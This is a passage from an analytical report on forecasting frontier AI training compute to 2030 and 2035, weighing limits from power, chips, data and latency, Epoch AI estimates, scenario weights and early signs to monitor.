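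Replacing a factor that has stopped improving can also lead to a different limit. For example, adding chips does not get training past the latency wall, and faster clocks no longer help much either.

The cases also suggest that new technologies are more often late than physically impossible. The table compares how long each technology took with how long its planners expected.

| Technology | Year of forecast | Expected | Arrived | Actual wait ÷ expected wait |
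|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-nanometre features | 1992 | 2007 | about 2003 | 0.7 |
| New insulating material | 2001 | 2005 | 2007 | 1.5 |
| FinFETs | 2001 | 2007 | 2011 | 1.7 |
| Exascale computer | 2008 | 2015 | 2022 | 2.0 |
| 450-millimetre wafers | 2001 | 2013 | not by 2026 | over 2.1 |
| EUV in production | 2001 | 2005–2006 | 2019 | about 4 |

The median wait was about 1.8 times as long as planned. If a company promised a new kind of processor for 2030, a forecaster could therefore use about 2034 as the central estimate. Even a one-year delay can matter a lot. In the earlier illustration of how new hardware spreads, delaying the start of production from 2033 to 2034 halved the gain in computing capacity by 2035.

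The multiplier suits only technology that nobody has yet made in volume. Companies making more of something they already know how to build have sometimes finished early, as TSMC did with packaging and xAI did with the first phase of Colossus. The measured lead times are a better guide for existing types of data centres and chip factories.

Efficiency tends to improve faster when power is scarce. Titan, Oak Ridge's leading supercomputer in 2012, performed about 2.1 billion operations per joule. Less than ten years later, Frontier performed about 52 billion. Efficiency therefore grew about 1.4x a year, compared with the 1.28x that Epoch AI measured for AI chips. At the faster rate, the largest training run of 2030 would need about half as much power as at the slower rate.

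Forecasters should therefore assume faster efficiency gains in scenarios where electricity is scarce than in those where it is plentiful. If they vary the two independently, their lowest compute forecasts will be too low. But some gains can happen only once. A data centre that uses one watt for cooling and other overhead for each watt of computing can cut its power use by 45% by reducing that overhead to 0.1 watts. Removing the last 0.1 watts would save only 9% of the remaining power. Developers may also use the savings to train larger models, in which case total power use does not fall.

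Mills and Huber's error suggests that forecasters should check their starting point with a second method. An error of a factor of eight is more than a year's growth in training compute, and estimates of today's largest run may be off by almost as much. Scenarios can show this uncertainty by using several plausible starting values as well as several growth rates.

### A selected sample

Roadmaps fail less often than their famous failures suggest. People remember the forecasts of 28.8 GHz processors and of an internet that would use half the grid's electricity because the errors were so large. Few people write about projections that came true, such as the one that processors would reach 2.1 GHz in 2001.

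A single roadmap can look accurate or inaccurate depending on which of its forecasts are checked. The 2001 roadmap's clock speed forecast for 2016 was off by a factor of about seven, but its forecast for the spacing of metal lines was almost exactly right.

The table of delays has the opposite bias because it mostly covers technologies that succeeded, as do the delays from laboratory to factory. X-ray lithography, by contrast, never entered mass production of leading chips, and many other candidates disappeared before anyone forecast a date for them.

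A fairer test would take several old roadmaps, chosen before anyone looked at the results, and score every line in them. Until someone does this, the multiplier of 1.8 is only a rough guide. A forecaster could try values from 1 to 4 and see whether the scenario's conclusion changes.

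## How are the branches combined, and what range do they give?

In each scenario, a developer needs power, chips and data at the same time, so the scarcest of them sets the size of the largest training run. The forecaster then has to weight each scenario by its probability, because only one of them can happen.

### The smallest ceiling

A ceiling is the largest training run that one input would permit if developers had plenty of everything else. In the extrapolation branch,

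largest possible run = smallest of the ceilings for power, chips, data and latency

Epoch AI applied this rule in its 2024 study of what would be feasible by 2030.

| Input | Largest run it permits in 2030 (FLOP, 80% interval) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30–1e32 |

The rule reverses where developers can choose between alternatives. They can train on one campus or on several linked sites, so Epoch AI takes whichever permits the larger run. Linked sites need both power and bandwidth, so within that option the smaller of the two counts:

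power ceiling = larger of (one campus, smaller of (power at all sites, bandwidth between sites))

Epoch AI found that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would be feasible, with power the most likely limit, followed by chips. Removing the tightest limit would allow larger runs only up to the next limit. With unlimited electricity, for example, chips would still limit the largest run to about 9e29 FLOP in Epoch AI's median case, 4.5 times the overall estimate. More data would make no difference unless both power and chips were also more plentiful.

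### Why dependence matters

Suppose power, chips and data each have a 70% chance of permitting a run of a certain size. If the three are independent, the chance that all permit it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If they always move together, it is 70%. If shortages never coincide, the three 30% chances of a shortage add up to 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that the run is possible. A forecaster who estimates each input well can therefore still be badly wrong about the run by misjudging how the inputs are related.

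Chip and power supply could rise together or diverge. A boom in AI investment would pay for both power plants and chip factories, but a war over Taiwan would cut off chips and leave data centres with spare electricity.

Epoch AI included such links in a simulation that repeatedly draws values for all the uncertain inputs. It expressed these links as rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. It chose 0.5 between the growth of US data-centre power and the growth of chip production, since investors who pay for one will probably pay for the other. It chose −0.7 between the length of training runs and gains in chip efficiency, because developers have less reason to keep runs short when chips improve slowly.

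Two of the published correlations look wrong. Epoch AI argues that developers will train for longer if power or chips are scarce, so run length should be negatively correlated with growth in the supply of each, but the table lists +0.5 for both. This pairs long runs with plentiful supply and short runs with scarce supply, which makes the range of outcomes too wide.

The ceilings also have some inputs in common. Epoch AI based its estimate of one company's share of AI power on its estimate of that company's share of AI chips. If its estimate of the chip share is too high, both ceilings are too high.

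The table below shows a rough estimate of how much this matters, made by fitting a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale to each of the four intervals and taking the smallest ceiling.

| Relationship between ceilings | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1e28 | 1e29 | 6e29 |
| Always move together | 2e28 | 2e29 | 2e30 |

A run of 2e29 FLOP has about a one-in-three chance of being feasible if the ceilings are independent, and about a one-in-two chance if they move together. Epoch AI calls such a run "likely possible", which suggests a higher chance. That wording is partly justified because the power estimate relied on cautious 2024 forecasts that have since risen. If the chance that power permits the run were 80% instead of 50%, the overall chance would be between 52% and 80%.

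None of these ceilings accounts for cost. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost around $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long. A forecast of what developers will actually train also has to include their willingness to pay as a limit. In the example with three inputs at 70%, adding a fourth independent input at 70% would lower the joint chance from 34% to 24%.

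### The data ceiling

Larger models need more data to use their compute well. At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of six operations per parameter per token becomes

training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text once duplicates are removed, enough for a run of 7.5e28 FLOP. The stock could be as small as 100 trillion tokens, or as large as 3,000 trillion if private data is included. Because the formula squares the number of tokens, this 30-fold range in text becomes a 900-fold range in compute, from 3e27 to 2.7e30 FLOP.

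Images and video could add about as much again, or about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and treats each image or second as worth 22 tokens of text. The figure of 22 comes from one unusually compact way of encoding images, and Epoch AI considers anything from 2 to 290 possible. Audio adds at most 100 trillion tokens.

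After adjusting for quality and repeated use, Epoch AI estimates that there are 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion usable tokens. The top of the range requires several generous assumptions. The stock of data would have to consist of 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, and it would have to double by 2030. If developers discarded 80% of it as too low in quality and trained on the rest ten times, they would have the equivalent of 24 quadrillion tokens.

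Data is a less strict limit than power or chips, because developers can enlarge a model without adding data and accept a smaller improvement for each extra FLOP. They can also generate data with existing models. Epoch AI left this option out of the ceiling but estimated how much compute it would take. Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters and wants to train a successor with ten times the compute. The successor has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it takes 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N operations per token. The old model uses 2N operations to write a token, or about 20N if it works step by step to produce better text. In the second case, generating the data takes about as much compute as training on it. If chips limit the total, the final run can then be only about half as large, and a forecaster has to decide whether the compute used to generate data counts as training compute.

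In 2024 there was little evidence that generated data would work for frontier models, but reasoning models have since strengthened the case. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. Generating data works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's 2025 report concludes that public text may run out before 2030 but that data as a whole probably won't.

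### Why Epoch AI gives both 2e29 and 1e29

The 2025 report projects that the largest runs will reach about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, half the 2024 figure. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly reconcile the two numbers, which it calculated differently. The 2024 figure is the smallest of several ceilings, while the 2025 figure extends the past trend of 4–5x a year, and Epoch AI states it as a round power of ten.

In 2024, the trend and the ceilings happened to agree. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 and assumed growth of 4.1x a year for six years:

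3.8e25 × 4.1⁶ ≈ 2e29 FLOP

The 2025 report describes its projection of 1e29 FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time, which implies a starting point of about 1e26 FLOP. However, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5e26, and 1,000 times that would be 5e29. The gap between 1e29 and 2e29 is therefore smaller than the uncertainty in the starting point, and is no reason to think that the limits have tightened.

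A training run of 2e29 FLOP at the end of 2030 would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4 did in mid-2025. Reaching that size in five and a half years requires growth of about 3x a year. This is well below the recent rate of 5x a year, and below the 3.6x a year that would remain if runs stopped getting longer. Continued growth at 5x a year would lead to 3.5e30 FLOP, which is above the top of the range that Epoch AI estimates power supply would allow.

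The growth rate needed to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 rises with every year that passes without a larger training run. If Grok 4 is still the largest run at the end of 2026, compute would have to grow 4.5x a year from then on. If GPT-6 Astra used 2.6e27 FLOP, the top of the rough range based on its reported hardware and training time, 3x a year would still be enough.

Epoch AI defends its reliance on the trend by noting that extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest run of 2024 fairly well. It also argues that single runs have room to grow faster than the world's chip stock, because in 2025 each used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. That room is limited. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, the installed stock 2.3x, and run length 1.15x (the middle of the range Epoch AI expects through 2030), the share of the stock that one run needs rises 1.7-fold each year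 and reaches about 36% after five years. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected a single company to own 10–40% of AI chips, so even at the top of that range, one run would occupy almost all of the largest owner's chips. The full trend is therefore harder to sustain to the end of 2030 than the 3x annual growth needed to reach 2e29 FLOP.

### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) contains several figures for 2030 that are easy to confuse. Policymakers are likely to see these figures there first, because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report. The table converts the figures to FLOP using Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.

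| Statement about 2030 | Starting point used here | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 125-fold growth without hitting hard limits | Grok 4 | 6e28 |
| About 3,000-fold growth if 5x a year continues | Grok 4 | 1.5e30 |
| 10,000 times GPT-4, on the existing trend | GPT-4 | 2e29 |
| 100,000 times GPT-4, as far as chip supply allows | GPT-4 | 2e30 |

The figures span a factor of more than 30. Some of the spread comes from comparing a trend with a ceiling, and some probably comes from differences in the period covered. Growth of 5x a year gives exactly 125x after three years and 3,125x after five, so both figures may describe the same rate. The comparisons with GPT-4 closely follow Epoch AI's 2024 study, including its assumption that one company will own 10–40% of AI chips, so they add little independent support to its result.

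Bengio and colleagues also put the stock of high-quality public text at only about 10 trillion tokens, a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole indexed web. By the formula above, that would support a training run of 3e25 FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 4's. Developers have evidently gone further by using lower-quality text, repeating or generating data, or training with fewer tokens per parameter, so the stock of high-quality text alone is a poor guide to the ceiling on training compute.

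For capabilities, the report uses four scenarios from the OECD, in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible and gives no probabilities. None of them depends on a new kind of computing hardware, so they mostly divide up the extrapolation branch. They also can't be converted directly into FLOP. For example, progress could stall because developers can't get enough chips, or because they get the chips and larger runs bring disappointing returns, and a run of 2e29 FLOP would be surprising only in the first case.

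### From 2030 to 2035

Epoch AI's three investment scenarios provide a range for the extrapolation branch after 2030. In the median scenario, Epoch AI expects spending on the largest cluster to slow to 20% growth a year as power and chips become harder to get. In the aggressive one, growth slows to 30%. In the conservative one, spending stays flat. If the compute a dollar buys keeps improving by 1.3x a year and runs get no longer, the scenarios lead to these figures:

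| Scenario | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Growth in compute after 2030 | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 4e28 | 1.3x a year | 1.5e29 |
| Median | 2.6e29 | 1.56x a year | 2.4e30 |
| Aggressive | 1.3e30 | 1.69x a year | 1.8e31 |

The gap between the lowest and highest scenarios widens from about 30x to about 120x. Even the aggressive scenario ends below the slowest of Sharma's three trajectories, in which compute grows at least 3.5x a year until 2035.

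A forecaster can combine the scenarios by choosing a threshold and averaging the probabilities of reaching it. Averaging the figures in the last column would be a mistake. Their mean is 6.9e30 FLOP, nearly three times the median scenario, because the aggressive scenario makes up almost all of the total.

### Weighting the branches

Take a threshold of 1e31 FLOP by the end of 2035, which lies between the median and aggressive scenarios. The overall chance that someone trains a model this large is

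chance = sum over branches of (weight of branch × chance within branch)

The branches must not overlap, so the forecaster needs a rule for futures in which new hardware and an unforeseen discovery both change the limits. One option is to count such a future in the unforeseen-discovery branch whenever the discovery moves the result outside the range the other branches cover.

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose the extrapolation branch has a weight of 80% and a 20% chance of reaching the threshold. The new-principle branch has a weight of 15% and a chance of 50%, and the unforeseen-discovery branch has 5% and 40%. Then

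0.80 × 20% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.05 × 40% = 16% + 7.5% + 2% = 25.5%

The next table changes some of the inputs. Each cell lists the extrapolation branch, then the new-principle branch, then the unforeseen-discovery branch.

| Change | Weights (%) | Chances (%) | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 / 15 / 5 | 20 / 50 / 40 | 25.5% |
| Double the new-principle weight | 65 / 30 / 5 | 20 / 50 / 40 | 30% |
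| Double the chance in the extrapolation branch | 80 / 15 / 5 | 40 / 50 / 40 | 41.5% |
| Raise the unforeseen-discovery weight to 20% | 65 / 15 / 20 | 20 / 50 / 40 | 28.5% |
| The same, but most surprises reduce compute | 65 / 15 / 20 | 20 / 50 / 10 | 22.5% |

Doubling the weight of the new-hardware branch from 15% to 30% adds only 4.5 percentage points to the combined probability. This moves 15 points of weight from a branch with a 20% chance to one with a 50% chance (0.15 × 30 = 4.5). Doubling the chance in the extrapolation branch adds 16 points, because that branch carries 80% of the weight. For this threshold, a forecaster would learn more from better estimates of power, chip supply and spending than from debating when optical processors will arrive.

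The 15% weight on new hardware is generous, since that hardware would have to enter volume production by about 2033 to matter much by 2035. The 5% weight on unforeseen discoveries looks low, since the counts of past surprises suggested reserving 20% or more over only five years. The last two rows of the table raise the second weight to 20%, which moves the result by just three points in either direction. The forecast is therefore fairly insensitive to the branch that forecasters know least about, as long as its weight stays modest.

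That conclusion depends on the threshold. Known technology would almost certainly not reach 1e33 FLOP, which is ten times the top of Epoch AI's range for the latency wall. If we keep the original weights and use invented chances of 0.5% for known technology and 20% each for new principles and unforeseen discoveries, the overall chance is 4.4%, and about nine tenths of it comes from the last two branches. These two branches therefore matter more to someone worried about extreme outcomes than to someone who wants a central estimate.

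Doing the arithmetic correctly also doesn't show that the inputs are right. Informed people disagree even about well-defined events. In a pilot study described by Bengio and colleagues, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting in general. If two groups differed by the same ratio about the chance in the extrapolation branch, with one at 20% and the other at 50%, their overall forecasts would be 25.5% and 49.5%.

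### Signs to watch

The following signs would justify revising the weights or the chances.

| Date | Sign | Branch | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | A credible estimate puts a run above 1e27 FLOP | Extrapolation | The frontier is growing again after Grok 4 |
| End of 2027 | OpenAI has about 12 GW of capacity | Extrapolation | Developers are carrying out their spending plans |
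| End of 2027 | Models keep improving on generated data as public text runs short | Extrapolation | Data is unlikely to be the smallest ceiling in 2030 |
| Before 2028 | Finished data centres stand idle for lack of electricity | Extrapolation | Power is binding earlier than Epoch AI expected |
| End of 2028 | A cluster costing over $100 billion is under construction | Extrapolation | Spending is above the conservative path |
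| End of 2028 | Someone funds a leading-edge factory for a new kind of processor | New-principle | Volume production by 2033 is possible |
| Start of 2033 | Such a processor is in volume production and can train large models | New-principle | New hardware could change the largest runs of 2035 |
| End of 2028 | The largest run is below 1.6e27 or above 1.4e29 FLOP | Unforeseen-discovery | The described branches may have missed something |

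OpenAI's capacity is one of the earliest tests. The company expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW by the end of that year, up from 1.9 GW two years earlier. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and would have around 18 million with 12 GW and chips that improve by 1.28x a year. A fifth of those could perform about 3e28 FLOP in 130 days, well above the 8e27 needed by then for growth of 3x a year from Grok 4. OpenAI could keep up with that growth even if it reached only half of its target.

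Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database shows that a site exists and roughly how much power it has, but not how its owner uses the chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI also began publishing estimates of how the largest developers divide their compute among research, training and inference. If capacity grows on schedule but the share for training keeps falling, the forecaster should lower the probability assigned to the extrapolation branch.

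Epoch AI considered power unlikely to limit training before 2028, so a few sites delayed for lack of power in 2027 would be weak evidence of a power constraint. Delays that stopped a leading developer from starting its largest planned run would be much stronger evidence.

No one can list specific signs of an unforeseen discovery, so the last row of the table uses a range. The lower end assumes that spending stopped growing after Grok 4 and compute rose only as fast as chips became cheaper, by 1.4x a year. The upper end assumes that compute grew 5x a year throughout. A result outside the range would not prove that there had been a surprise, because the estimate of the run could be wrong by a factor of several. The forecaster should look for a cause before moving any weight, because a long training pause or a war over Taiwan would belong to an existing scenario.
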